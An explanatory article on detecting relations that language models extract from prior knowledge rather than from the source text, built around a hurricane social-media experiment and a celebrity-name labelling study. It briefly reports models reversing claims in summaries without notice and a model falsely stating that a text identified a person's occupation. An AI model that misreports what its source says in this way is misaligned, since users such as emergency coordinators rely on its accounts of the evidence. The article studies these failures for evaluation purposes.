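# Model priors versus textual evidence in information extraction: detecting relations the source does not support

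## What it means for a text to support a relation

Relation extraction turns prose into short structured statements that a computer can store and search, usually in the form (subject, relation, object). From the sentence "Steve Jobs briefly attended Reed College", an extractor should produce something like (Steve Jobs, student at, Reed College). Cause and effect is one such relation, and people often write it as a bare pair, (cause, effect). The order matters because (flood, power cut) and (power cut, flood) are different claims.

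Programmers once built extractors from hand-written rules, and later from classifiers trained on labelled sentences. Large language models now do the job by following a written instruction. They handle slang and fragments far better than the rules did, but it is now unclear from the output whether a model gave a relation because the text contains it or because the model's training makes it likely.

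Emergency agencies have a practical interest in whether a text supports a relation. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration publishes detailed reports on what a hurricane damaged and why, but these take a lot of labour and come out after the event. Residents post about flooded roads and dead power lines during the storm. Jeong, Vishnubhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Causal Relations Extraction in Social Media*, tried to extract causal relations from such posts, because coordinators can't tell from a list of damage what caused each failure or what may fail next.

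### A hurricane post and its causal links

Suppose a resident writes this during a hurricane (the post is invented):

> Mill Road is under water because the creek burst its banks, so nobody can drive out of the trailer park. Ambulance had to turn back. No power on the east side either.

The resident uses "because" and "so" to state two causal relations outright: the creek flooded the road, and the flooded road trapped the people in the trailer park. *A Multi-Level Benchmark for Causal Language Understanding in Social Media Discourse* (Ding, Ping and colleagues, 2025) calls this explicit causality. In implicit causality, no such word appears, and the reader infers the link from context, the meaning of a verb or the way the events fit together. The ambulance is an implicit case. No connective ties it to the flood, but any reader will infer that the driver turned back because of the water.

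Implicit links are too common to discard. Of 600 causal Reddit posts that trained annotators labelled, Ding and colleagues counted 243, about 40%, that expressed the link implicitly. Those posts concern the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share may well differ in messages typed on a phone during a flood, but an extractor that looks only for "because" would probably miss many links there too.

The post does not support the relation (flooding, power outage). It mentions both events, and floods do cut power, but the word "either" only adds one more item to a list of troubles. Water may have reached a substation, wind may have brought down a line, or the utility may have switched the area off as a precaution. The resident gives no hint of the cause and may not know it.

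A wrong guess here could delay repairs by hours. A coordinator who reads (flooding, power outage) might send pumps to a dry substation and hold the line crews back until the water falls, even though a tree lying across a cable well away from the creek caused the outage.

### Where the extra link comes from

Developers train a language model on enormous amounts of text by adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. The trained model can state many facts without being given a source. Researchers call this stored knowledge prior knowledge, or parametric knowledge.

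A model also learns patterns from the same process. Storm coverage often mentions flooding and power cuts together, frequently with "caused" between them. Once a model has written "flooding" in the cause slot, "power outage" is likely to fill the effect slot, whatever the post contains. The post also changes the probabilities, sometimes enough to determine the answer. The finished pair doesn't show how much the learned pattern and the post each contributed.

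Models may also be biased towards causal relations in general. In the survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models*, Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) discuss causal hallucination, the tendency to report a causal link between two events when the text gives none. They suggest this may happen because writers mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" but seldom record that two events are unrelated. This explanation is a conjecture, and it does not fit every model. The survey also describes Qwen models with the opposite fault, causal neglect, in which they declined to infer a link, citing insufficient information, when the text gave enough evidence. Instructing a model to be more cautious could therefore easily replace invented links with missed ones.

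Zhao and colleagues also distinguish general causal facts from claims about what caused a particular event. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, but that does not settle whether it caused a particular patient's cancer. Similarly, a model has good grounds from its training for "floods cause power cuts", but an extractor's user wants to know whether this flood caused this power cut.

### Truth and support

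A relation can be true or false of the world, and separately the text can support it or fail to. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, cross the two questions in a study of models that label texts about people. Their scheme carries over to the hurricane post:

| | True of this storm | False of this storm |
|---|---|---|
| **The post supports the link** | The resident blames the creek, and the creek did flood the road | The resident blames the creek, but a burst water main flooded the road |
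| **The post does not support the link** | The model adds (flooding, power outage), and water had in fact reached the substation | The model adds (flooding, power outage), but a fallen tree had brought down the line |

In the burst water main example, the resident made the mistake, and an extractor that reports the resident's claim is working correctly. *Causally fooled in the name of being honest?* (García Corral, Béchara and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which a traveller couldn't land in Tokyo because Godzilla had taken over the runway. The sentence links a cause to an effect, even though the cause is fictional. Gemma-7b-It, an older Google model, answered that the sentence was not causal because Godzilla does not exist.

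It is less clear how often models make this mistake. García Corral and colleagues conclude that larger models mostly rely on the wording of the sentence. When they tested models on fake news instead of political speeches, GPT-4o lost only 5 points on F1, a score out of 100 that penalises both missed and wrongly reported cases. But Llama-405b, the largest Llama model they tested, lost 40 points, and the fake-news set had only 50 sentences, so the conclusion about size looks weak.

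Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, found the opposite effect of model size. They asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for the truth of the central claim. Every model with alignment training, the later training that makes a model safe and helpful, reported the claim less faithfully when it conflicted with what the model had learned. The gap ranged from 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points and was wider in the larger models of a family. Some summaries reversed the claim without notice. Summarising a document differs from extracting a pair from a sentence, and the reversals clustered on sensitive topics that most flood posts never touch, though posts that spread rumours can. If residents write that officials flooded a neighbourhood on purpose, an agency tracking the rumour needs that link extracted as they wrote it.

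In the table's two unsupported cases, the post and the model's output are the same, and only the state of the substation differs. A phone call to the utility reveals the error in the case where a tree brought down the line. The same call confirms the link in the case where water reached the substation, so the extractor appears to work even though the post doesn't support the relation.

Wang and Song call a label of this second kind "factually correct but methodologically invalid". Their example is a text that names a famous actor but gives no occupation. A model that fills in "actor" is right about the person, but the text does not support the label. They give three reasons why the usual checks miss such errors: outside records agree with the label, human checkers who recognise the name may fill the gap in the same way, and a random sample will seldom include the sparse texts about famous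 people in which the problem arises. A disaster analyst who has worked through ten hurricanes may likewise fill gaps in a text from prior knowledge.

An unsupported link is a problem even when it is true, partly because users read the output as a report of what happened in this storm. A pair that a model drew from its training describes what usually happens, so it is partly luck if the pair is right this time. The same pair may be wrong for the next storm, and the extractor will be just as likely to return it.

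Inferring relations that the text does not support also distorts counts. Suppose 300 residents mention high water and a power cut without connecting them, and the model connects them every time. The database now shows 300 reports that flooding caused the outage, though no resident said so and every report reflects the same expectation in the model. An analyst would take them for strong evidence because they seem to come from 300 people on the spot. Anyone who later uses the database to study whether floods cause outages in that county will mistake the model's expectation for a finding.

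### Where inference ends

The obvious remedy is to forbid prior knowledge altogether, and some annotation projects have come close. The Linguistic Data Consortium's *ACE (Automatic Content Extraction) English Annotation Guidelines for Relations* (2008) tell annotators to mark a relation only if the sentence itself gives evidence for it. Annotators may record a family tie from "He and his brother worked for Comcast" but not from "Frank and James worked for Comcast", even if another part of the document makes clear that the two are brothers.

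That works tolerably for family ties and employers. It breaks down for causes, because reading implicit causation takes knowledge of the world. Lascarides and Oberlander (1993), in *Temporal Coherence and Defeasible Knowledge*, compare two short texts:

> Max switched off the light. The room was pitch dark.

> Max opened the door. The room was pitch dark.

The sentences have the same structure, but in one, Max made the room dark, and in the other it was dark already. Only a reader who knows something about lights and doors can tell the difference. Another of their pairs reverses the direction of cause: one man takes an aspirin because he is sick, and another is sick because he took an overdose. A reader with no prior knowledge could not make sense of these texts, or of the ambulance on Mill Road.

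A better rule comes from textual entailment, the study of when one text justifies a conclusion stated in another. The guidelines for the Text Analysis Conference's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) allow a reader to combine the text with background knowledge, provided that the knowledge alone would not be enough to reach the conclusion. Annotators could infer that ice is melting in the Arctic from a sentence about shrinking permafrost, because they knew that permafrost contains ice. They could not infer that ice is melting in the Antarctic from a quotation about a man-made "problem". The surrounding article had told them what the problem was, but the quotation itself added nothing to what they knew.

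The guidelines also rule out knowledge about the particular case from other sources. In one text, a trial is expected to start on 16 December, and another document confirms that it did. Annotators still had to answer that the first text does not establish that the trial started, since court dates often slip.

As a working test for extraction, a text supports a relation if a reader who knows the language but not the event could still infer the relation from the text. Knowing the language has to include the everyday knowledge that goes with its words, such as that an ambulance can't drive through deep water. A reader who has never heard of this hurricane would therefore still connect the ambulance to the flood. The same reader would learn that the east side has no power, but not what caused the outage.

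The difficulty in applying the test is deciding what "follow" means. General knowledge about storms makes it fairly likely that the flood cut the power, but standards differ on how likely is enough. The Text Analysis Conference asks whether a typical reader would infer that the conclusion is "most likely true", and some readers might accept the outage link under that standard. The Linguistic Data Consortium is stricter and accepts a relation only if every reasonable interpretation of the sentence includes it. A prompt for automatic checking in *Averaging Bias* (2026) requires that the source directly support or trivially entail a claim, and that doubtful claims be rejected.

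Lascarides and Oberlander call a text unreliable when its natural reading gives relations between events that differ from the real ones. For cases in between, one can therefore ask whether the post would mislead readers if the link were false. If the ambulance had turned back because of another call, the resident's wording would mislead every reader, so the post supports the ambulance link. It does not support the outage link, because the resident could have written the same post without misleading anyone if a fallen tree had cut the power. Later text can change the result. If the resident's next post mentions the other call, the ambulance link loses its support.

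Researchers do not always agree on which relations a text supports. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) found that models did much worse at recovering causal links as the source texts became less explicit. To illustrate what a human reader infers, they describe athletes who spend extra time training, coaches who notice better attitudes, and results that beat expectations. They assume the reader will conclude that practice raised confidence and that confidence improved performance. The link from practice to results seems fair, but the link from confidence to results is more doubtful, since a sports reporter could have written the same sentences about a team whose mood and results both improved through training alone.

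Annotators often disagree about whether a text supports a causal relation. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) lists five tests that annotators use, including whether the cause came first, whether the effect was just as likely without it, and whether the text can be rephrased as "Due to X, Y". Even with these tests, annotators agreed only about 30% to 50% of the time. The rephrasing test is too lenient on relations that are plausible but unsupported, because almost any of them can be put in this form. For example, "Due to the flood, the east side lost power" reads naturally even if the source never links the outage to the flood.

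Zadrozny also reports that newer GPT and Gemini models reach 88% to 91% agreement on causal relations between events, far above the human figure. This is encouraging for consistency, but it can't show that a text supports a link. Models that learned from similar text will have similar expectations about floods and power cuts, so they could agree perfectly by all adding the outage link to the resident's post.

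## The hurricane experiment: causes extracted from relevant and irrelevant posts

Because models can agree on a link that no post contains, Jeong and colleagues used official reports to build independent reference graphs of causes and effects for two 2017 hurricanes, Irma and Harvey. They compared these with the graphs that language models extracted from social media posts. They also ran the models on posts that annotators had marked as useless for disaster work. From those posts, GPT-5.5 still returned links in the Irma reference graph, and it returned no wrong ones.

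### Reference graphs from storm reports

A causal graph is a set of variables, such as "flooding" and "power outage", joined by arrows, each of which links a cause to an effect. Researchers score the extracted links against a reference graph, which is a causal graph drawn up by experts. Nobody had published one for Irma or Harvey, so Jeong and colleagues built their own.

Jeong and colleagues started from an impact chain, a diagram that climate researchers use to trace how a hazard leads to damage. A flood chain, for example, links heavy rain to high water and high water to losses. It also shows what makes the losses worse, such as houses on the flood plain. The team took their variables and initial links from a storm chain developed in research on Alpine regions. For each hurricane, they then deleted every link that the US National Hurricane Center's report did not explicitly support. Two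 PhD-level researchers in disaster response and prediction reviewed the result.

As described, this procedure only deletes links, so the reference contains only links that experts already expected of storms in general. It can't include links specific to Irma that the general chain lacked. A model with no information about Irma could find many of the reference links from general knowledge of how storms do damage, so the design favours prior knowledge.

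The reference graph also describes the storm rather than the content of the posts. Suppose many residents blame their power cut on a closed substation, but the official report never mentions it. A model that correctly extracts this claim loses points, while a model can gain points by producing a link that is in the report but that no post supports. The score measures truth, or at least agreement with the official account, rather than whether the posts support the link.

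The share of extracted links that the text supports can differ widely from the share that match a reference graph, even when the text and graph come from the same source. Saklad and colleagues had models rebuild causal diagrams from the academic papers that contained them, then checked each extracted link against both the diagram and the paper's text. Between 85% and 90% of the links had some support in the text, but only 17% to 33% matched the diagram.

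### Posts, prompt and models

The posts came from two public collections of Twitter messages. Alam, Ofli and Imran (2018) built the first, *CrisisMMD*, by searching for storm names, keeping English posts with pictures, and paying workers to label them. For the second, *HumAID*, Alam, Qazi and colleagues (2021) used location data to discard posts from outside the disaster area, because eyewitness reports are the most useful to aid organisations. After removing duplicates, Jeong and colleagues had 9,824 posts about Irma and 10,662 about Harvey.

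The hurricane experiment tested three models. Mistral-7B is a small model that anyone can download. GPT-5.5, from OpenAI, is much larger and reasons before it answers. Grok 4.3, from xAI, also reasons and can search social media.

Small models can't process ten thousand posts at once, so the researchers split them into batches of 20. A model returned a list of pairs for each batch, and the researchers merged the lists into one graph without duplicates.

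The prompt named the hurricane, listed the variables the model could use, and asked for causal relations that were "explicitly stated or reasonably implied in the posts". It told models without search to rely only on the posts supplied. It asked for a list of relations but did not mention that the list could be empty.

The words "reasonably implied" leave the hardest decision to the model. They allow an extractor to include the ambulance that turned back on Mill Road, but they could also justify adding (flooding, power outage).

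### How the scores work

Jeong and colleagues took their metrics from Saklad and colleagues. A link counts as correct if the reference graph has a link from the same cause to the same effect.

> Precision = correct links ÷ links returned

> Recall = correct links ÷ links in the reference graph

They calculated the same two figures for variables, and then combined everything in a single F1 score:

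> F1 = 2 × (correct variables + correct links) ÷ (variables and links returned + variables and links in the reference graph)

This makes F1 flattering, since the prompt has already supplied the variables and the model only has to pick from the list.

The other main metric is structural Hamming distance, the number of changes needed to turn the extracted graph into the reference graph, so lower values are better.

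> Distance = wrong links + missed links − reversed links

A link that points the wrong way is counted twice, once as wrong and once as missed, and the subtraction reduces this to one error. To compare graphs of different sizes, researchers divide the distance by the number of possible links, which is *n* × (*n* − 1) for *n* variables.

The normalised distance only lightly penalises models that return very few links, because most possible links are absent from the reference graph. Of the ten models that Saklad and colleagues tested, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest F1 (0.295) but the best normalised distance (0.103), while Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest F1 (0.535) and a slightly worse distance (0.108).

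### The results

In the main run, Grok 4.3 scored an F1 of 0.75 on Irma and 0.71 on Harvey. GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and 0.66, and Mistral-7B scored much lower. A program that drew links at random scored 0.12 on both storms.

Much of Grok's lead seems to come from its search. When Jeong and colleagues gave Grok and GPT-5.5 the same posts, the two models scored almost the same, at 0.72 and 0.68. A search made years after a storm can also return posts written long after it, including some that summarise the official report. xAI's restrictions prevented the researchers from downloading the posts Grok had found, so they couldn't check whether any were of this kind.

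For the second run, they turned search off and used only CrisisMMD posts labeled "not informative", 677 for Irma and 799 for Harvey. They reasoned that these posts contain no relevant information about the disaster, so any link a model returned must come from its prior knowledge. In the table, the first figure in each cell is from the relevant posts and the second is from the irrelevant ones.

| | Link precision | Link recall | F1 | Distance |
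|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Irma**, Mistral-7B | 0.21 → 0.17 | 0.20 → 0.05 | 0.46 → 0.34 | 17.2 → 12.4 |
| **Irma**, GPT-5.5 | 0.64 → 1.00 | 0.45 → 0.28 | 0.71 → 0.58 | 9.6 → 8.6 |
| **Irma**, Grok 4.3 | 0.63 → 0.80 | 0.57 → 0.25 | 0.75 → 0.54 | 9.4 → 9.9 |
| **Harvey**, Mistral-7B | 0.36 → 0.43 | 0.20 → 0.11 | 0.52 → 0.35 | 12.6 → 11.0 |
| **Harvey**, GPT-5.5 | 0.66 → 0.47 | 0.37 → 0.13 | 0.66 → 0.41 | 9.2 → 11.2 |
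| **Harvey**, Grok 4.3 | 0.62 → no graph | 0.44 → no graph | 0.71 → no graph | 9.1 → no graph |

Each figure is an average over ten runs. Repeating the runs shows how much a model's answer varies on the same posts, but the experiment covers only two storms.

### Counting the Irma links

Jeong and colleagues publish averages and not the number of links behind them. The counts below are a reconstruction for GPT-5.5 on Irma.

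The raw and normalised distances imply that there were eight variables. GPT-5.5's distance on the relevant posts was 9.6, or 0.17 when divided by the number of possible links. That gives about 56 possible links, which matches the 8 × 7 = 56 links possible among eight variables.

The number of reference links can be calculated from the results on the irrelevant posts. Precision there was 1.00, so GPT-5.5 returned no wrong links and the distance of 8.6 counts only missed links. Recall was 0.28, so the missed links are 72% of the reference graph, which must have had about 12 links. The other counts can be calculated from this total and the precision and recall scores.

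| GPT-5.5 on Irma (reconstructed averages) | Relevant posts | Irrelevant posts |
|---|---|---|
| Links returned | 8.4 | 3.4 |
| Correct | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Wrong | 3.0 | 0 |
| Missed, out of 12 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| Distance | 9.6 | 8.6 |

These counts and the published figures for variables give F1 scores of 0.71 and 0.58, matching the paper. The published spread also fits, and it implies that GPT-5.5 returned three correct links in six of the ten irrelevant-post runs and four in the other four runs.

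Measured by distance, GPT-5.5 came closer to the experts without evidence than with it. With nearly ten thousand relevant posts, it found two more correct links but also added three more wrong ones. F1 is higher with the relevant posts, although the margin shrinks from 0.13 to about 0.09 when only the links are scored (0.53 against 0.44). Mistral-7B did even worse by distance. It scored 17.2 on Irma after going through all the relevant posts, while an empty graph would have scored 12.

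Agreement with experts can't prove that a model read the posts. The official report confirms all three or four links in GPT-5.5's second graph, but the posts the model was given were jokes, prayers and other messages that annotators had judged useless. An emergency manager who received only that graph would probably conclude that the model had read the posts carefully and reported only high-confidence links.

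For Harvey, by contrast, the relevant posts clearly improved the graph. The same method gives eight variables and about 11 reference links. GPT-5.5 found about 4.1 of those links from the relevant posts, along with 2.1 wrong ones. From the irrelevant posts, it returned about three links, only half of them correct. Two storms are too few to tell which result is typical.

### The missing baseline

The models beat the random graph in the main run, and Jeong and colleagues conclude from this that the models benefit from understanding the posts. The random graph is too weak a baseline to support that conclusion. It is as likely to contain an arrow from power cuts to hurricanes as the other way round, so any model with a rough knowledge of how storms work will beat it, even without the posts.

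Its published scores are also odd. The paper describes a program that links each pair of variables with probability 0.5, which should recover about half the reference links, but the reported recall is 0.08. The scores would fit a program that first picked a few variables at random and then linked pairs among them, but the paper doesn't mention this step.

A much better baseline is the same prompt with no posts. Batool, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of control in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Causal Discovery in Cerebral Palsy*, using two expert graphs about how children with cerebral palsy walk. They gave DeepSeek-v4-flash a description of the variables, either alone or with passages from a collection of more than 2,500 papers. They had removed the two papers that contained the answers.

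On a graph of what determines the energy used in walking, supplying the literature raised the model's F1 from 0.55 to as much as 0.83. On a graph of walking movements, the model scored 0.71 without any literature and only 0.63 with the best of four ways of supplying it. Compared only with a random graph, that 0.63 would have seemed to come from the literature. The hurricane experiment has no run without posts for Irma and Harvey, so we can't tell which of these two cases its scores resemble.

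The prompt alone may give away much of the answer, since it names the event and supplies the variables. In *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 only a dataset's name and list of variables, and asked for the causal links. GPT-4 reproduced three small, famous graphs perfectly but scored zero on four newer graphs published too late to be in its training data.

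Despite the zeros, a variable list may not be harmless when the graph is new, as the Irma graph was. One of the four graphs, about Alzheimer's disease, was also tested with a method in which a language model builds the graph step by step. That method scored 0.54, again with no text or data. The model could not have memorised the graph, so general knowledge was enough for a middling score.

*LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 read the prompts for a set of causal benchmarks and rate, from 0 to 10, how much of the causal graph a reader could infer from them. A score of 10 means the context alone is nearly enough to recover the graph. A hurricane prompt with variables such as flooding and power cuts would probably score quite high.

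### Memory of Irma or knowledge of storms

GPT-5.5 can't have memorised the reference graph, because Jeong and colleagues had only just built it. But it may well have been trained on the National Hurricane Center's report, which had been online for years, and on news coverage of Irma. The second run cannot show whether the model drew on such material about Irma or simply listed what hurricanes usually do.

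The difference matters because an agency will use the extractor on the next storm, where memorized facts about Irma won't help. A model that relied on those facts would score worse than it did in the experiment, while one that relied on general storm knowledge would probably score about the same.

Studies of memorised graphs suggest ways to test whether a model is recalling a graph from memory. *Dynamic Expert-Guided Model Averaging for Causal Discovery* (2026) describes a direct test that gave gpt-5-nano the names of several causal networks and asked for their links. The model gave an almost perfect list for Asia, a well-known teaching example, and little or nothing for the others. *DMCD* (2026) describes running an extractor on an industrial dataset with neutral labels in place of the variable names, since only a model that had memorised the graph could still get it right. Neutral labels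 would make the posts in the hurricane experiment unusable, but the storm could be given an invented name.

### What "not informative" means

The posts in the second run may have contained relevant content, although Jeong and colleagues assume they did not. Under CrisisMMD's instructions, workers marked a text "not informative" if it was not useful for humanitarian aid. A post such as "My flight was cancelled because of Irma" (an invented example) would not be useful to aid workers, but it does state that the storm disrupted transport.

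The irrelevant posts probably held only a few hints, though these might be enough for three links. Under the instructions, workers also had to mark a text as informative if it reported damaged buildings, flooded streets, blocked roads or injured people, so most plain reports of damage should not be among the irrelevant posts. Alam and colleagues sought agreement among three workers on each label.

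It is also unclear whether Jeong and colleagues used the text label, the picture label or both. Workers labelled the text and the picture separately, and the two labels sometimes differ (Ofli, Alam and Imran, 2020, *Analysis of Social Media Data using Multimodal Deep Learning for Disaster Response*). Workers marked at least a quarter of the texts in the hurricane sets as not informative, which would come to about 1,000 Irma posts. Jeong and colleagues used 677, so they may have kept only posts whose text and picture were both marked not informative.

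The search terms could explain part of the difference between the storms. CrisisNLP's *CrisisMMD* page, which hosts the data, shows that the collectors searched for the bare names "Irma" and "Harvey" as well as for longer phrases. Harvey is the more common name, so more of the irrelevant Harvey posts may have had nothing to do with a hurricane. Reading the 1,476 posts would show whether this guess is right.

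### Grok's missing graph

Jeong and colleagues interpret the second run as ranking models by how much they depend on prior knowledge. From GPT-5.5's fairly high F1, they suggest that it depends on prior knowledge more. They credit Grok 4.3 with stricter standards of evidence because it returned no graph for Harvey.

F1 is a poor measure of a model's dependence on prior knowledge, because it rises when the model's guesses are right. Mistral-7B also returned links from the irrelevant Irma posts, but most were wrong, so its lower score may only show that it knows less about hurricanes. A fairer measure would count every link a model returns from posts without evidence, whether or not the link is correct.

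Grok was not consistently strict either. The Irma posts had the same label, yet Grok returned a graph for them with an F1 of 0.54, and about a fifth of its links were wrong. If Grok had a threshold for evidence, either the Irma posts met it, and so contained more evidence than the researchers assume, or Grok applied it unevenly.

Batching may exaggerate the contrast between Grok's results on the two storms. The 799 Harvey posts make 40 batches, and Grok had to return nothing for every one of them to produce no graph. The Irma posts make 34 batches, and an answer to just one would have been enough to produce a graph. The number of batches Grok declined on each storm would be a better measure of its caution than whether it produced a graph.

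### What merging does to errors

Merging also matters for GPT-5.5's results. A link enters the final graph if it appears in any batch, so each additional batch is another chance for a mistake. The 9,824 relevant Irma posts make 492 batches. If a model wrongly returns a particular link in 1% of batches, and the batches are independent, the probability that the link enters the merged graph is 1 − 0.99^492, or about 99%.

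The 34 batches of irrelevant posts would produce the same link only 29% of the time. GPT-5.5 had about 14 times as many chances to add a link, right or wrong, with the relevant posts, which alone might explain some of the three wrong links and the two extra correct ones. A fair comparison would use 34 batches of each kind.

Real batches are not fully independent because they share a model and a prompt. If the model's mistakes cluster in a few batches, a false link with the same 1% rate is less likely to be included.

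Even so, GPT-5.5's graph is surprisingly small for a merger of 492 lists. Of the 56 possible links among the eight variables, 44 are wrong. If the model had returned each wrong link in just one batch out of a thousand, the merged graph would contain about 17 of them, but it contains only three. Either GPT-5.5 was remarkably consistent, or the researchers filtered the lists in a way the paper doesn't describe.

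Merging also joins claims from different people. If one resident says that rain flooded a street and another says that floodwater damaged a cable, the merged graph shows a chain from rain to cable damage that neither described. Some researchers want such chains. *CaST* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links events across tweets when they are close in time and place, trained on about 167,000 Harvey tweets annotated for causal relations. Such annotations at least record the content of individual tweets, which a single graph for the whole storm cannot do. *Extracting the 'Why'* analyzes single sentences, using rules to separate statements about what caused a flood from statements about its effects.

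A simple fix is to count the batches in which each link appears. A link that appears by accident in 1% of 492 batches will appear in about five, so requiring 15 would exclude almost all such links. It would also exclude a real link that only a few residents had noticed, such as a blocked drain behind one flooded street. It would not exclude a link that the model regularly adds because of its priors, such as (flooding, power outage).

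## Experiments in which the text does not contain the answer

An evidence-removal test can catch a link that a model adds every time, by running the extractor on text that lacks the link. The irrelevant hurricane posts were a rough version of this test, because some of them may have contained evidence. Other researchers have removed that doubt by writing the texts themselves.

### Building a gap into the text

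Suppose a resident posts only "No power on the east side since six", which names no cause. If an extractor returns a cause for the outage, that cause came from somewhere other than the post. A program can count these errors by checking whether the cause slot is empty, so nobody has to judge whether the text supports the answer. This is an advantage because human and model judges may share the extractor's expectation that storms cause outages.

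More realistic tests are harder to score. The Mill Road post mentions flooding as well as the power cut, which makes a model much more likely to report the false link, but someone then has to decide that the wording doesn't imply a connection.

A model that returned nothing for every post would pass this test but be useless. Researchers therefore need a matched control, a nearly identical text that does contain the answer, such as "No power on the east side since six, the creek got into the substation". An extractor that relies on the post will return the flood link for the control and nothing for the original. If it returns the link for both, it is adding the link to the original, and if it returns nothing for both, it is missing the link that the control states.

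Researchers can remove the answer from a real document by deleting the evidence for it. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) describes a procedure for models that check claims. The model gives a verdict and cites its evidence, the researchers delete the cited passages, and the model judges the claim again from what remains. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds. An unchanged verdict is suspicious once no relevant evidence is left. After one round it proves little, because a long document may state the same fact twice, or the model may have cited the wrong passage, so that the real evidence was never deleted.

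Models sometimes give the right answer after the evidence has been removed. *SELD* (2026), a study of what gets lost when software shortens a text, used MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require several facts. It examined questions that a model had answered correctly from the original text and for which it also gave a usable answer from an unanswerable version. For 18.3% to 22.4% of these questions, the model gave the same correct answer both times. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses from the remaining sentences, but anyone who checked only whether the answers were correct would have missed the deletion.

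### Famous names in uninformative texts

Wang and Song ran the most careful test of this kind, on models that label texts about people. They took 995 of the people with the most-viewed English Wikipedia pages in the year to October 2026 and wrote short texts about ordinary people with the same names. Some of the texts describe a person who has joined a community choir or keeps a vegetable garden, and give no occupation, age or country.

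Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna were asked to label each person's occupation, age bracket, country and gender. They were told to use only what the text stated or clearly implied, and could answer "cannot determine" for any field.

Each text was also run with up to four control names in place of the celebrity's. One shared only the celebrity's first name, one shared only the surname, one differed from the full name by a single edit, and one was unrelated. Since the rest of the text was identical, any difference in the model's output between "Sheryl Crow" and an unrelated name must come from what the model had learned about Sheryl Crow.

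Claude and Gemini answered "cannot determine" every time for occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's real occupation in 17.0% of cases, the age bracket in 14.9% and the country in 6.8%. It never did so with the unrelated names. Given a text stating only that Sheryl Crow likes long walks and keeps a garden, the model labelled her an entertainer and explained that the text identified her as one.

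When the text did state the person's occupation, age and country, all three models labelled them correctly at least 99% of the time, so these results don't come from models that simply abstain.

GPT-5.6 Luna gave 359 specific labels for these three fields. The texts supported none of them, but 354 (98.6%) were true of the celebrity. A checker who looked up the answers instead of comparing them with the texts would have found only five errors and rated the model as excellent.

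Under the Text Analysis Conference's rule on background knowledge, even a name as distinctive as Sheryl Crow's does not count as evidence of her occupation, because anyone who knows that Sheryl Crow is a singer knew it before reading about the garden. The person in the text may also be a different Sheryl Crow.

Wang and Song also wrote texts that contradicted the celebrity's biography, for example by making the person a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg. All three models recognised more than 92% of the celebrities by name, yet none replaced the stated facts with remembered ones. GPT-5.6 Luna would therefore have scored perfectly on a test that used only conflicting texts. A likely reason is that a contradictory text supplies a different answer for the same slot, while a text with a gap offers no alternative to the remembered answer.

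Most gaps in disaster posts are of this kind. For example, a resident who mentions a power cut seldom adds that the flood did not cause it.

### Recalling a fact and applying a pattern

GPT-5.6 Luna filled in more when the person had been famous for longer. For occupation, the gap between celebrities and unrelated names was 30.7 percentage points among people whose pages drew steady attention, but 7.3 points among those with a single month of fame. By analogy, an extractor might add more remembered detail to a text about Hurricane Katrina than to one about last week's flood in a small county.

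The results for gender labels are a better guide to how models would handle that county flood. All three models often inferred gender from the name, even though the texts contained no pronouns and the correct answer was "cannot determine". For unrelated names, Claude abstained 83.1% of the time and Gemini 90.5%. These people had no biography to recall, so the models must have used a general pattern, such as that most people called Sheryl are women.

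A model that connects a flood to a power cut is also applying a general pattern. Claude and Gemini never supplied a celebrity's job from memory, but they sometimes followed a strong regularity. The comparison is imperfect because many annotators would accept that a first name implies a gender, but fewer would accept that a flood implies the cause of a particular outage.

A model can also abstain on every label and still be influenced by information from its training. In another part of the study, the models rated job applicants' suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, and some of the applicants' notes mentioned only hobbies. Gemini never assigned an applicant with a famous name the celebrity's occupation, but it rated these applicants 0.28 points higher on average than those with neutral names. Emergency software that uses a model to score the urgency of messages could have the same weakness,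 and a checker that looks for unsupported facts would not detect it.

### Incentives, reminders and masks

Adding one sentence to the prompt changed how often GPT-5.6 Luna filled in information missing from the text. When Wang and Song told the model that experts would check its labels and that inaccurate annotators were removed from the project, the difference in occupation labels between celebrities and unrelated names rose from 17.0 to 25.7 points. With a promised bonus for every specific answer, it rose to 29.3 points. In both cases, about 97.5% of the labels were still true of the celebrity, so the pressure mostly led the model to recall more facts rather than guess wildly.

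If a model takes accuracy to mean being right about the world, a demand for accuracy gives it a reason to fill in what the text leaves out. People who write prompts often include this demand because they believe it makes a model more careful. An extraction prompt should instead define an accurate answer as one that the text supports, and make clear that an empty answer carries no penalty.

Wang and Song tested two remedies, and each reduced the number of recalled occupations, ages and countries to zero. The simpler one is a reminder that the person in the text may share a name with a public figure but is not that figure. However, the reminder also made GPT-5.6 Luna less accurate on gender even when the text stated it, with accuracy falling from 85.9% to 77.7%.

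The reminder also changes the question, because once the model has been told that this Sheryl Crow is not the singer, it no longer has a reason to answer "entertainer". It can stop giving that answer without getting any better at detecting when the text lacks the answer. The reminder would also be false in many real collections, where a text that names a celebrity is usually about that celebrity. For example, an agency processing posts about Irma can't truthfully tell the model that the storm isn't Irma.

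The other remedy, masking, replaces each name with a neutral label such as "[PERSON]". Masking raised gender accuracy to 100% in all three models because it left the pronouns as the only clue. But it depends on software that finds every name, and it removes information that some tasks need. A relation extractor usually has to output the names, so its developers would need to number the labels and restore the names afterwards.

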